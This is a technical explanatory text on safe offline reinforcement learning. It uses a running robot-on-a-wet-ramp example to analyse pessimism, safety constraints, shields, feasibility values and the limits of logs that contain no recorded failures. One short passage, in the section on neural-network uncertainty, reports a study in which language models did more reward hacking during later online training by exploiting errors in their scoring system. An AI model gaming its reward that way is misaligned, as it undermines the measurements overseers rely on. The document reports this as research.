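Counting records works only when there are few distinct situations. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, therefore apply pessimism to whole policies. They estimate each policy's value with importance weights, usually adding a reward model as in the doubly robust estimator, and subtract a penalty based on the propensities of the actions it would take. Their method chooses the policy with the highest

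V̂(π) − *k* × *U*(π).

Here *k* is a multiplier that grows with the complexity of the set of policies. *U*(π) is the largest of three measures of uncertainty, and on the ramp it equals

*U*(π) = (1/*n*) √(Σ 1/β(π(*s*ᵢ) | *s*ᵢ)),

where π(*s*ᵢ) is the action that the policy would take in the *i*th recorded situation. A policy that would often take rare actions has a high *U*. The table gives the results for a version A log without falls, using weights alone.

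| Policy | Weighted estimate | *U* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast everywhere | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| Fast on dry ramps, slow on wet ramps | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

Going fast everywhere has the highest estimated value, but any *k* above about 0.05 reverses the ranking. In version B, going fast on a wet ramp has a propensity of zero, and Jin and colleagues set the value of any policy that goes fast there to minus infinity.

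The two-penalties argument applies here too, so the loss is at most 2*k* × *U*, where *U* is the value for the best policy. Only that policy needs good overlap, which is why the title puts "without" in quotation marks. If the best policy has poor overlap, the method still does about as well as any policy in the set with good overlap, up to that policy's own penalty. Jin and colleagues extend the guarantee to logs from programs that gradually stop trying actions they estimate to be worse.

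The method performs far better on the ramp than the theorem guarantees. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires a *k* of about 73, and the resulting bound allows a loss of up to 2.0 per crossing, more than the entire range of scores. The bound would fall below 0.004, the true difference between the two policies in the table, only after about five billion crossings. Jin and colleagues suggest choosing *k* by cross-validation, which tests policies learned with different values of *k* on held-back records. If the log contains no falls, neither do the held-back records, so the test would tend to favor a *k* low enough to let the robot go fast everywhere.

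The method also needs the true propensities. A company can usually supply them if its own software chose the actions at random with set probabilities, but a hospital can't for its doctors. Jin and colleagues leave estimated propensities to future work, because the usual analysis of estimation errors depends on good overlap everywhere. If ten out of a thousand crossings were fast, the true propensity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the correct weight could be anywhere from about 55 to 210.

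### Harm outside the reward

A lower bound on reward protects against harm only if the reward includes the harm. Suppose the ramp log recorded falls as a separate cost, so that the reward was 0.01 for going fast and 0 for going slow. The range of rewards would shrink to 0.01, and so would the penalty in proportion. In version A, the lower bound for going fast on a wet ramp would be 0.01 − 0.004 = 0.006, so the pessimistic robot would go fast on every wet ramp. Some researchers nevertheless argue that pessimism can keep agents safe without safety labels, and the next section examines that claim.

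When cost is measured separately from reward, pessimism requires an upper bound on cost. *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization* (Amani and Yang, 2021) proposes an algorithm called Safe-DPVI that is pessimistic about both. In every state and at every step, it keeps only the actions whose upper bound on expected cost is within a limit τ, then picks the one with the highest lower bound on reward. If no action qualifies, it uses a policy that the engineer already knows to be safe.

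Suppose the limit τ on the chance of a fall is 1%. In version A without falls, the 95% upper bounds calculated earlier are 25.9% for going fast on a wet ramp, 0.3% for going slow there and 0.07% for going fast on a dry ramp. The robot must therefore go slow on most wet ramps, but it could go fast on up to 2.7% of them because the limit applies to the average over its random choices. Hoeffding's cruder bound is 1.8% even for going fast on a dry ramp, which exceeds the limit, so with Hoeffding's bounds the robot always uses the known safe policy.

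Amani and Yang prove that the learned policy meets the limit τ with high probability, but their guarantee on its reward is weaker than the one for ordinary pessimism. The bound on the loss multiplies the uncertainty by 2 for ordinary pessimism and by 2 + 2*H*/(τ − τ₀) for Safe-DPVI, where *H* is the number of steps and τ₀ is the highest expected cost of the known safe policy in any state. With one step, a limit of 1% and a safe policy that never causes a fall, the factor is 202. It grows without bound as τ₀ approaches τ. In states missing from the log, the robot's safety depends on the known policy, so the engineer needs evidence from outside the log that this policy is safe there.

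### Limits on total cost

Many safety problems limit the total cost of a run instead of the cost of each step. A common approach subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and repeatedly adjusts the weight. The program finds a policy that scores well on this difference, checks whether the policy breaks the limit, and raises or lowers the weight accordingly. The drawback is that the program must estimate the cost of every policy it tries, including policies that the log doesn't cover.

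If the penalty on falls starts at zero in version B, the program may first try the policy that goes fast everywhere. If missing falls are counted as zero, this policy would appear to be within the limit, so the penalty would never rise. A pessimistic estimate would raise the penalty, but it could also raise it for a harmless policy that has few records. The penalty therefore reflects gaps in the data as well as actual harm.

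*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025, revised 2026) avoids evaluating these policies separately. Its algorithm, PDOCRL, searches over how often a policy would visit each state-action pair. It expresses this frequency as a weight times the pair's frequency in the log, so any pair missing from the log has a frequency of zero. Flow constraints require the visits to each state to match the arrivals from earlier steps. Earlier methods like this had to recover a policy from the weights afterward, which normally requires knowing the log's distribution, which is unknown. PDOCRL instead includes the policy in the search.

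The guarantee requires the log to cover a best policy that satisfies the constraints, with a known upper bound on that policy's concentrability coefficient. Some policy must also satisfy the constraints with room to spare, and the class of value functions must be able to represent the value of every policy under consideration. Ko and colleagues show that a weaker assumption can fail. In one of their counterexamples, the candidate functions include the correct answer, but the optimization can still return a policy worth 5/8 when the best is worth 1.

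Even when these conditions hold, the learned policy may exceed each limit by about *C* × √(*L*/*n*), where *L* is a logarithmic term for the size of the function classes. With *C* = 2, *n* = 10,000 and *L* = 10, this is about 0.06, ignoring other constants. A robot with a 1% limit on falls could then fall on 7% of crossings and still satisfy the guarantee.

Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL on eight simulated robot tasks from the BulletGym benchmark. The table shows averages over the tasks for PDOCRL and some of the methods they compared it with. Costs are divided by the limit, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit.

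| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all recorded runs (BC-All) | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| Copy only safe runs (BC-Safe) | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Adjust a price on cost (BCQ-Lag) | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| Reweight the log, then extract a policy (COptiDICE) | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| PDOCRL | 0.30 | 0.30 |

PDOCRL was the only method with an average cost below the limit on every task, but it earned a reward of 0.10 or less on four of the eight. Some of its safety may therefore come from accomplishing little. On one drone task, the average cost was 0.84 with a spread of ±1.01, so some runs must have broken the limit. The log must also have contained plenty of unsafe behavior to learn from, unlike one from careful operators, because copying all of it produced more than three times the allowed cost.

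### Falling back on the operator

A cautious policy can also copy the operator wherever the log has too few records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced this method, known as SPIBB. If a state-action pair has fewer records than a set threshold, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the operator did in that state. It gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

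With a threshold of 50 in version A, the robot would go fast on every dry ramp and on 1% of wet ramps, just as the operator did, so it would keep the operator's small risk of falling. If the rare records of a dangerous action are mistakes, such as giving penicillin to an allergic patient, SPIBB repeats the mistakes at the same rate, while the lower-confidence-bound rule would usually avoid them.

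SPIBB guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the new policy is at most ζ worse than the behavior policy. The required threshold is very high. *More for Less* (2023) gives it as

*N* = 32*V*² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|*S*||*A*|2^|*S*| / δ),

where *V* is the largest possible value, and |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. On the ramp, with *V* = 1, no later steps and δ = 5%, keeping the loss below 0.01 would require about two million records of each pair.

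Researchers use much lower thresholds in practice. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a threshold of 3 in three of its four benchmarks and 7 in the other. Under either threshold, the ten fast crossings in version A would count as well recorded, and in the 60% of logs without a fall, SPIBB would go fast on every wet ramp.

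SPIBB also needs the behavior policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves guarantees for a version that estimates this policy from the log, but the estimate is least reliable in rarely logged situations, where SPIBB depends on it most. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, SPIBB with an estimated policy found the best policy less often as the log grew, because rare events began to appear, but too few times to judge. It recovered only with much larger logs. In states that never appear in the log, the estimate used by Galesloot and colleagues gives every action the same probability, so a robot that can go fast or slow would go fast half the time on its first icy ramp.

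### Adding a shield

SPIBB compares the new policy with the old one, so its guarantee is only as good as the operator's behavior. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which removes actions that could be too dangerous. The engineer must supply a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a map of which transitions are possible. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Use the log to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each possible transition.
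2. For each action, find the lowest probability, within those intervals, of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. Assume that the system acts as safely as possible after that action.
3. Remove the action if its worst-case probability of failure is θ or more.
4. Apply the same restriction to the behavior policy, and run SPIBB with the remaining actions.

Suppose the engineer's map allows any crossing to end safely or in a fall. Assume also the 90% overall confidence used in the experiments and intervals centered on the observed fall rates. In a version A log without falls, the worst-case risk is then about 50% for going fast on a wet ramp and 5% for going slow, so a θ of 20% would remove the fast action and keep the slow one. In version B, the worst-case risk of going fast is nearly 100%. Because the log contains no falls, the information about them comes from the map and the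 list of unsafe states.

Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per setting on four simulated tasks. The shield improved average results and the average of the worst 1% of trials, especially when the log was small. In a maze based on Pac-Man, the worst 1% of trials with the shield did better than the average trial without it. On a simulated frozen lake, small logs led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

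Three of the four experiments set θ at 20%, which would be far too high for many real systems. Going fast on a wet ramp has a true fall risk of 5%, so with a long enough log this shield would allow it. Galesloot and colleagues found a similar effect in some tasks, where the shielded behavior policy got worse as more data narrowed the intervals and more actions passed. With θ at 1%, each action on the ramp would need about 25,000 crossings without a fall to pass. If no action passes, the method uses those closest to the threshold, and its formal guarantee no longer applies.

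Risk can also build up over a run, because the shield calculates each action's risk as if the safest possible actions would follow. With a 20% threshold, it could allow a robot to take ten actions in a row that each carry a 10% risk of an accident. The robot's chance of completing all ten safely would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

### Too little caution and too much

The lower-confidence-bound rule penalizes an action for having fewer records than its alternatives. If all the actions have few records, the penalties cancel out. Suppose a log contained only ten fast and ten slow crossings of wet ramps. Both penalties would be 0.387, and in the 60% of such logs that contain no fall, the robot would go fast. The guarantee would still hold, but it would only limit the loss to 0.77 per crossing. An absolute limit on cost, as in Safe-DPVI, would prevent the robot from always going fast, because ten safe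 crossings cannot rule out a fall rate of 25%.

Caution can also give up gains that the log supports. As Steier notes, pessimistic methods avoid poorly recorded choices even if their true value is high. Suppose the operator had gone fast on only a quarter of dry ramps. The log would contain 2,250 fast dry crossings without a fall, but with Hoeffding's penalty, the robot would still choose slow. It would lose all 90 points that the best policy earns over 10,000 crossings. With the rule of three, which gives a tighter bound for rare events, the robot would go fast.

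A tighter penalty can also be dangerous if it depends on how much the recorded rewards vary. In some simulations with five options, Jin and colleagues used a simplified penalty proportional to the standard deviation of each option's rewards. On the ramp, ten fast crossings without a fall all score 0.01, so their standard deviation and the penalty are both zero. The learner would then go fast on wet ramps, just as it would without pessimism.

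Jin and colleagues' other simulations show that the best amount of caution depends on the log. When the log covered the best actions well, pessimism usually did better than choosing the highest estimate. When coverage of each action alternated between good and poor, a small penalty helped but a large one could hurt. When the best actions were very rare, neither approach learned a good policy.

### Uncertainty from neural networks

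Large systems can't count records for every situation, so engineers often estimate uncertainty by training several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same log. They use the networks' disagreement as the penalty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles tend to be more accurate than the alternatives, but warns that ensembles' predictions and uncertainty estimates may not match reality outside the data.

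Networks can make similar predictions because they all generalize in the same mistaken way. If every network trained on version B learned the additive pattern described earlier, each would predict a score of 0.01 for going fast on a wet ramp. The penalty would be zero for the one action the log doesn't cover. Predictions from networks that start with different random parameters often differ more on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the log guarantees that they will.

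The typical size of the disagreement also varies from task to task, so *UNIQ* (2026) rescales it with conformal calibration, which sets error margins by checking predictions against held-back data. This can correct the margins for situations like those in the log. But in version B, the held-back records contain no fast crossings on wet ramps, so they can't show whether the margin there is wide enough.

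Caution during offline training may also fail to protect a system that keeps learning after deployment, although people commonly assume it will. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), language models trained offline to stay closer to their original behavior did more reward hacking during later online training, as they moved into unfamiliar territory and exploited errors in the system that scored them.

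## Is a policy that stays close to safe records itself safe?

Pessimism pushes a learner to stay close to the records of careful operators. Under certain conditions, this keeps the policy safe without safety labels, but it can fail when the log contains states that look safe even though they already lead to an accident.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline learners on deliberately corrupted rewards. They set every recorded reward to zero, replaced it with a random number between 0 and 1, or reversed its sign. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms, including some agents with the true rewards for comparison.

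In one task, a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper must move forward quickly without falling. A run ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. In a log from a moderately skilled policy, runs lasted 457 steps on average. A pessimistic algorithm called ATAC, trained on this log with reversed rewards, kept the hopper up for 998 steps. It scored 91.5 on the true task, compared with 44.3 for the recorded runs and 84.8 for ATAC trained with the true rewards. Even with a log of random actions, in which the hopper fell after 22 steps on average, training with reversed rewards kept it up for 959 steps.

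The table gives the average run length for the hopper and for a two-legged walker, whose recorded runs lasted 840 steps. CQL is a popular algorithm that lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions. Li and colleagues deleted the falls themselves from the logs with wrong rewards, so the table also includes results for the true reward with the falls deleted.

| Robot and algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
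|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATAC | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, CQL | 851 | 504 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Walker, ATAC | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, CQL | 991 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

ATAC kept both robots upright whatever the reward, but CQL did not. With CQL, the walker also fell early when the reward was correct but the data contained no falls, as would be the case for an engineer with an accident-free log. The wrong rewards were therefore not the main reason for CQL's failures.

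Li and colleagues also used the simulator to choose how pessimistic ATAC and CQL should be. For each log and reward, they tried four levels of pessimism, kept the one with the best true score in simulation, and then trained new agents with it. An engineer who had only a log could not choose the level this way, and too little pessimism might have let the robots fall.

### Pessimism as a constraint

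Li and colleagues explain the results by showing that pessimism acts as a constraint to remain in the support of the log. Let *c*(*s*, *a*) be 1 for a state-action pair outside the support and 0 for a pair inside it. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes the recorded reward, right or wrong, subject to

E[*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …] = 0.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the constraint comes from. Suppose a run has *H* steps and each reward lies between −1 and 1. The log doesn't determine the rewards outside its support, so a pessimistic learner has to do well even if they are very low. Imagine that every step outside the support costs an extra λ. A policy that never leaves the support still scores at least −*H*. The learned policy scores at most *H* − λ*N*, where *N* is the expected number of steps it spends outside. If the learned policy is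 at most *g* worse than the one that stays inside, then

−*H* − (*H* − λ*N*) ≤ *g*, which gives *N* ≤ (2*H* + *g*)/λ.

The chance of ever leaving the support is at most *N*. If a run lasts 100 steps and *g* is negligible, a λ of 20,000 keeps that chance below 1%. More pessimism means a larger λ, and more data reduces *g*.

This constraint keeps a robot safe only if every state in the log is safe and some policy can stay within the log's support for the whole run. Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning is "intrinsically safe" under these conditions, whatever the rewards.

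Performing the task well with wrong rewards requires a further condition, called positive data bias. Among the policies that stay in the log's support, those that do well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one. The hopper log meets this condition fairly well because its longest runs also have the highest scores. An agent that only tries to stay in the support therefore learns to hop forward.

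Broader data can weaken this bias. When a log mixed runs from many hopper policies, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward but between 48 and 77 with wrong rewards, although the hopper still stayed up for more than 900 steps. A third robot, the half-cheetah, always runs for 1,000 steps, so the length of a run doesn't indicate its quality. With a log that mixed medium and expert runs, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and at most 46.4 with the wrong ones, below the recorded runs' average of 64.4.

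Broader data can also make a wrong reward dangerous on the ramp. In version B, a learner that keeps to recorded actions goes slow on wet ramps whatever the rewards. Suppose instead that a version A log is a hundred times longer, with 1,000 fast crossings on wet ramps and about 50 falls, and that the sign of every reward is reversed. Going fast on a wet ramp then has an average reward of 0.04 and a Hoeffding penalty of 0.039, so its lower bound is just above zero. The lower bound for going slow is just below zero, so the pessimistic robot goes fast and falls on 5% of wet ramps.

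Li and colleagues also tested the safety claim directly on 16 simulated navigation and pushing tasks. They deleted every recorded step with a cost and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialized method for each task, which could also learn from the unsafe steps, did so on seven. But the limit was a total cost of about 34 per run, and ATAC's lowest average was about 17. On the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, its cost was about three to six times the limit. So removing every unsafe step from the log did not produce policies that avoided such steps. One possible reason is that deleting a collision leaves the steps just before it in the log.

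### Safe states with no way out

A robot sliding toward the edge of a ramp has not fallen yet, so a cost signal that marks falls is still zero. If no action can stop the slide, the state is infeasible, meaning that harm has not happened yet but is unavoidable. A policy can therefore enter a recorded state with zero cost and still have an accident.

Engineers can find such states by looking ahead. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduces a method called FOCAL, gives each state a violation score *h*(*s*) of −1 if its cost is zero and 25 if it isn't. The feasibility value is the least achievable worst violation from a state onward:

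*V*(*s*) = min over policies of the largest *h*(*s*ₜ) from now on.

If *V*(*s*) is zero or less, some policy can avoid harm from that state. If it is positive, none can. When each action leads to a single next state *s*′, the value satisfies the recursion

*V*(*s*) = max{*h*(*s*), min over *a* of *V*(*s*′)}.

The value *V* of the best future from a state is therefore the larger of its present violation *h* and the lowest *V* among the states it can reach next. Suppose that every fall on the ramp begins with a slide that the robot can't stop. A fallen robot has *V* = 25. A sliding robot has *h* = −1, but it can only end up falling, so *V* = max{−1, 25} = 25.

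FOCAL learns these values by fitting a version of the recursion to recorded steps, with a discount factor close to 1. When an action can lead to several states, the fit averages over them. Going fast on a wet ramp leads to a slide 5% of the time, so its value is about 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 25 = 0.3. FOCAL would classify the action as unsafe because this value is above zero. With a 3% risk, the value would be −0.22 and FOCAL would classify the action as safe. The boundary with these scores is a risk of 1/26, or about 4%. An engineer who wanted a stricter limit would have to raise the score of 25.

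The recursion can only carry information about harm backward from recorded harm. If every state in a log has a cost of zero, every *h* and every learned value is −1, so the slide would get the same value as a dry ramp.

### A handler who catches the robot

In a third log of the ramp, version C, a handler walks beside the robot and catches it whenever it starts to slide. Because of this protection, the operator lets the robot go fast on half of the 1,000 wet ramps. The log contains 500 fast crossings on wet ramps, about 25 slides and no falls. Going slow never causes a slide, so a safe policy can stay within the log. After deployment there is no handler, and every slide ends in a fall.

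Whether pessimism prevents those falls depends on how the log records a catch and how the learner interprets it. In the estimates below, a fast crossing receives its usual reward of 0.01 at the start. The log has the same number of wet-ramp records for each speed, so their penalties cancel.

| Treatment of a catch | Estimate for fast on a wet ramp | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Record stops at the slide, and the learner assumes the worst outcome | 0.01 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.04 | Slow |
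| Record stops at the slide, and the learner treats the run as finished | 0.01 | Fast |
| Record continues with the robot upright again | 0.01 | Fast |

The theorem covers the first case. The log contains no action taken during a slide, so every such action lies outside the support. Going fast causes a slide on 5% of wet ramps, so the constraint rules it out. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent must reach a key without touching lava. The data collectors stopped each run as soon as the agent touched the lava. The learner gave these shortened runs the lowest possible return. It reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, while a policy that copied the recorded actions failed.

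In the second case, the learner adds no future loss after the slide, which is how many programs handle the end of a run. Li and colleagues explain that an end marker effectively adds a state where the agent can stay forever without leaving the support. They deleted the hopper's falls because the agent could otherwise have satisfied the constraint by falling.

The third case violates the theorem's assumption that actions have the same consequences in the log and after deployment. The handler caused the recorded recovery, and a learner that relies on it would cause about 50 falls over the next thousand wet ramps. Pessimism about unrecorded actions would not help, because the log makes slides look harmless.

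Treating every shortened record as an accident would create other errors, because a run may also end when the battery is empty, the shift is over or the robot has reached its destination. In experiments with a robot arm, Li and colleagues marked successful runs as complete, which the learner treated as staying at the goal indefinitely, while failed runs timed out. With reversed rewards, ATAC inserted a peg in 92% of attempts, compared with 58% for copying the recorded actions. The learner still needed to know which endings were good, even though it didn't need the correct rewards. Li and colleagues point out that the original simulator's data, without these markers, would generally lack the helpful bias.

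### How copying drifts away from the log

A policy that only copies the operator has no penalty for reaching unfamiliar states. Even if it rarely makes mistakes in the states that the operator visits, one mistake can lead to an unrecorded state, where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers call this compounding of errors imitation drift.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the standard bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let a run have *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Before its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the operator, so ε correctly describes its error rate. After the first mistake, the bound assumes the worst, a cost of 1 on every remaining step. If mistakes are equally likely at each step, the expected extra cost is at most

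ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

If the mistakes are concentrated at the start of the run, the bound rises to ε*T*². With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the extra cost is up to 5 when mistakes are evenly spread and up to 10 when they come first. The extra cost can grow with the square of the run's length only if mistakes are hard to undo. A robot that always returned to familiar states after a single bad step would have an extra cost of only ε*T*, or 0.1.

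For an accident that ends the run, the chance of making any mistake matters more than the number of bad steps. This chance is at most ε*T*, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run but can still be large. If a policy matched the operator on all of 10,000 independent held-out steps, ε could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the chance of a mistake could then be up to about 30%.

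Pessimism about unfamiliar states can reduce drift. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, detect these states with an ensemble of models that predict the next state. They lower the estimated values of unfamiliar states so that the policy tends to avoid them or head back toward familiar ones. However, they acknowledge that they can't bound the error in unfamiliar states, because the log has no rewards or transitions from them. When a robot is sliding, the value estimates may strongly favor returning to the recorded states, but the robot may have no data on how to do it. Asking an expert what to do in the states the robot reaches can correct the drift, but this requires new data.

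### Learning dead ends from recorded deaths

When bad outcomes are common in a log, a learner can estimate which states lead to them. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi et al., 2021) does this for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It defines a dead end as a condition in which a patient will die whatever treatments follow. A dead end resembles an infeasible state, but it is defined by the probability of death instead of the worst violation.

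Their method gives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The value of a treatment then satisfies

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where the maximum applies only if the patient's stay continues. Under the best later treatment, −*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the probability of death, and at a dead end it is 1 for every treatment. A second value function, with a reward of +1 for survival, provides a check, because a dead end should also offer no chance of recovery.

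Fatemi and colleagues use these values to limit how often each treatment is given, not to choose the best one. If a treatment leads to a dead end with probability at least λ, a secure policy gives it with probability at most 1 − λ. They prove that keeping the probability of each treatment below 1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*) makes a policy secure. The rule forbids a treatment entirely only if it is certain to lead to a dead end. It would let the robot go fast on the wet ramp up to 95% of the time, even though going fast there leads to an unstoppable slide 5% of the time. A system that must avoid rare accidents needs a stricter threshold.

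The method identified apparent dead ends in the sepsis records and found differences between secure treatments and those that doctors gave. It could learn from the many deaths in those records, but version C of the ramp log contains no falls, so every value would be zero and the method would not identify the slide as a dead end.

Poor overlap can also produce false dead ends. The definition of a dead end covers all possible treatments, but the records contain only the treatments that doctors tried. If doctors usually stopped active treatment once a patient reached a certain condition, nearly all the logged patients with that condition would have died. The method could then label the condition a dead end even if an untried treatment would have saved some of them.

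### Tests on mostly safe data

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, make the safety of the recorded behavior an explicit assumption. Their behavior policy must be random enough to explore but must stay within a known set of safe states. They point out that ordinary offline methods do not guarantee safety by staying close to the data, because the data may include unsafe states. Their method learns the value *Q* of each action and then adjusts the behavior policy β:

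π(*a* | *s*) is proportional to β(*a* | *s*) × exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ).

The larger λ is, the closer the new policy stays to the old one and the less the estimated values influence it. In version A of the ramp log, which breaks the safety assumption, the choice of λ can be decisive. If the log contains no falls, going fast on a wet ramp appears to be worth 0.01 more than going slow. The robot went fast on 1% of wet ramps in the log, and it would do so on 2.7% with λ = 0.01 and 99.6% with λ = 0.001.

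The method also mixes a little uniform randomness into β so that the formula never contains a zero probability. Lim and colleagues note that this is harmless during training, because the unmodified behavior policy collects the data. But if a robot trained on version B sampled its actions from the formula with a 1% mixture, it would go fast on about 0.5% of wet ramps, assuming that the value of the unrecorded action stays at zero. It would fall on about one in 4,000 wet ramps.

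Lim and colleagues tested the method on a frozen lake with 16 squares and on balancing a pole on a cart, where they counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. Their policies usually tilted the pole less than those from other methods with similar scores. But when they had to estimate a behavior policy for continuous actions from a safe dataset, the result was too cautious and performed poorly. They also acknowledge that a policy fitted to safe records may still leave the safe states. The tilt limit has a weakness similar to that of the fall signal on the ramp, since a pole at 8 degrees may already be moving too fast to save.

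To test FOCAL on logs with fewer violations, its developers retrained it for three simulated robots, using only the 20% of runs with the lowest total cost. The resulting policies had an average cost of zero on all three tasks, but two of them earned much less reward.

| Task | Average cost of the retained runs | Reward, full log | Reward, retained runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
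| Hopper | 18.9 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Half-cheetah | 10.8 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The cost limit was 10, so even the retained runs exceeded it on average. Fewer than 3% of the runs in the full logs had no violations, which was too few to train on alone. FOCAL could therefore still learn its feasibility values from examples of harm.

Even with the full logs, those values were often wrong. On three other tasks, FOCAL classified its action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation in the same run. Some of these actions may have been safe, with a later mistake causing the violation. Its developers still conclude that FOCAL can't guarantee safety in every state, partly because its accuracy depends on how well the log covers the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. When Xue and colleagues trained standard methods on logs with no violations, the policies broke the safety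 limits on nearly every task.

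## What outside knowledge can stand in for missing failures?

Engineers usually know something about a danger that their log does not show. They may know that grip fades gradually as a ramp gets wetter, or be able to describe a fall. If this knowledge is correct, it rules out some of the worlds that fit the log equally well. The first methods below need only an assumption about how fast risk can change, and the last use recorded examples of failure.

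### Risk that changes gradually

Version B of the ramp log allows any fall rate from 0 to 100% for going fast on wet ramps. Khan and colleagues narrow such worst-case bounds by assuming smoothness, which means that an action's average outcome can differ between two situations by at most *L* times the distance between them. If the fall rate in a recorded situation *x*′ is *f*(*x*′), the fall rate in an unrecorded situation *x* is at most

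*f*(*x*′) + *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′).

Each recorded situation gives a limit of this kind, and the lowest limit applies.

Suppose the robot had a sensor that measured wetness from 0 to 100, and its controller kept it from going fast above 20. The log contains fast crossings at every level up to 20, all without falls. The remaining 10% of ramps have wetness levels spread evenly between 20 and 100, so on average they are 40 units from the nearest fast crossing. Ignoring sampling error, the bounds for a robot that always goes fast are as follows.

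| Largest rise in fall rate per unit of wetness | Highest average fall rate above 20 | Overall fall rate |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0 to 10% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 20% | 0 to 2% |
| 0.2 percentage points | 8% | 0 to 0.8% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 4% | 0 to 0.4% |

If the true average above 20 is 5%, the overall rate is 0.5%, and the narrowest interval is wrong.

Under the limit of 0.2 points, an engineer could let the robot go fast up to a wetness of 25, because the fall rate there would be at most the break-even rate of 1%. But if the wheels suddenly lost their grip at a wetness of 22 and the fall rate jumped to 5%, the robot would fall more often than the break-even rate on ramps between 22 and 25.

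The log can't determine *L*. Recorded falls that became rapidly more common with wetness would rule out small values, but a log without falls fits every value, including zero. *L* therefore has to come from physics or from experience with similar wheels. The smoothness assumption also can't prove that an action is harmful, because the lower end of every interval stays at zero when the log contains no falls.

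### A description of the danger

An engineer can often say what counts as a failure even if none is on record. Xue and colleagues designed a method called PROCO that combines such a description with a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It works as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks on the log to predict the next state, and keep the five that predict held-back records best.
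2. Give a language model a description of the robot's observations and of the safety rule. Ask it to write a cost function that is slightly more cautious than the rule, so that it also marks states close to a violation.
3. Test the function on 100 unsafe samples, all of which it should mark, and on the safe log, where it should mark 10% to 30% of the states. Report any failure to the language model and ask for a new version, up to ten times.
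4. Start from recorded states, add noise to the current policy's actions, and predict what follows. Mark a predicted state as unsafe if any of the five networks leads to a state that the cost function marks. Keep only the simulated runs that contain a violation.
5. Relabel the log with the cautious cost function. Use the log and the simulated violations to learn which states are infeasible, with a version of the recursion from the previous section that assumes the worst of the networks' predictions.
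6. Train the policy on the original log, using these feasibility values to steer it away from danger.

In one task, the rule forbade a robot from coming within 0.3 meters of a hazard or touching a pillar. The language model's first function used exactly 0.3 meters for hazards and marked only 2% of the safe log. Its second function used 0.6 meters and a wider margin for pillars, and marked 40%. The accepted version used 0.45 meters.

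The unsafe samples revealed a different problem in a task with a speed limit. A function that flagged speeds at or above 95% of the limit still missed two of the 100 violations, because the robot recorded its speed only at the end of each step and could have gone faster during the step. Widening the margin from 5% to 10% still left one violation undetected, and the language model then widened it to 15%. Without recorded violations, an engineer could not have found this mismatch by checking the function against the log.

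Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, 12 in navigation and 5 with speed limits. They removed every unsafe step from the training logs but kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the cost function. They then added PROCO to LSPC, CAPS and FISOR, three existing methods for safe offline learning. In the table, a task counts as safe if its average cost is at most 1.

| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Mean cost, alone | Mean cost, with PROCO | Mean reward, alone | Mean reward, with PROCO |
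|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

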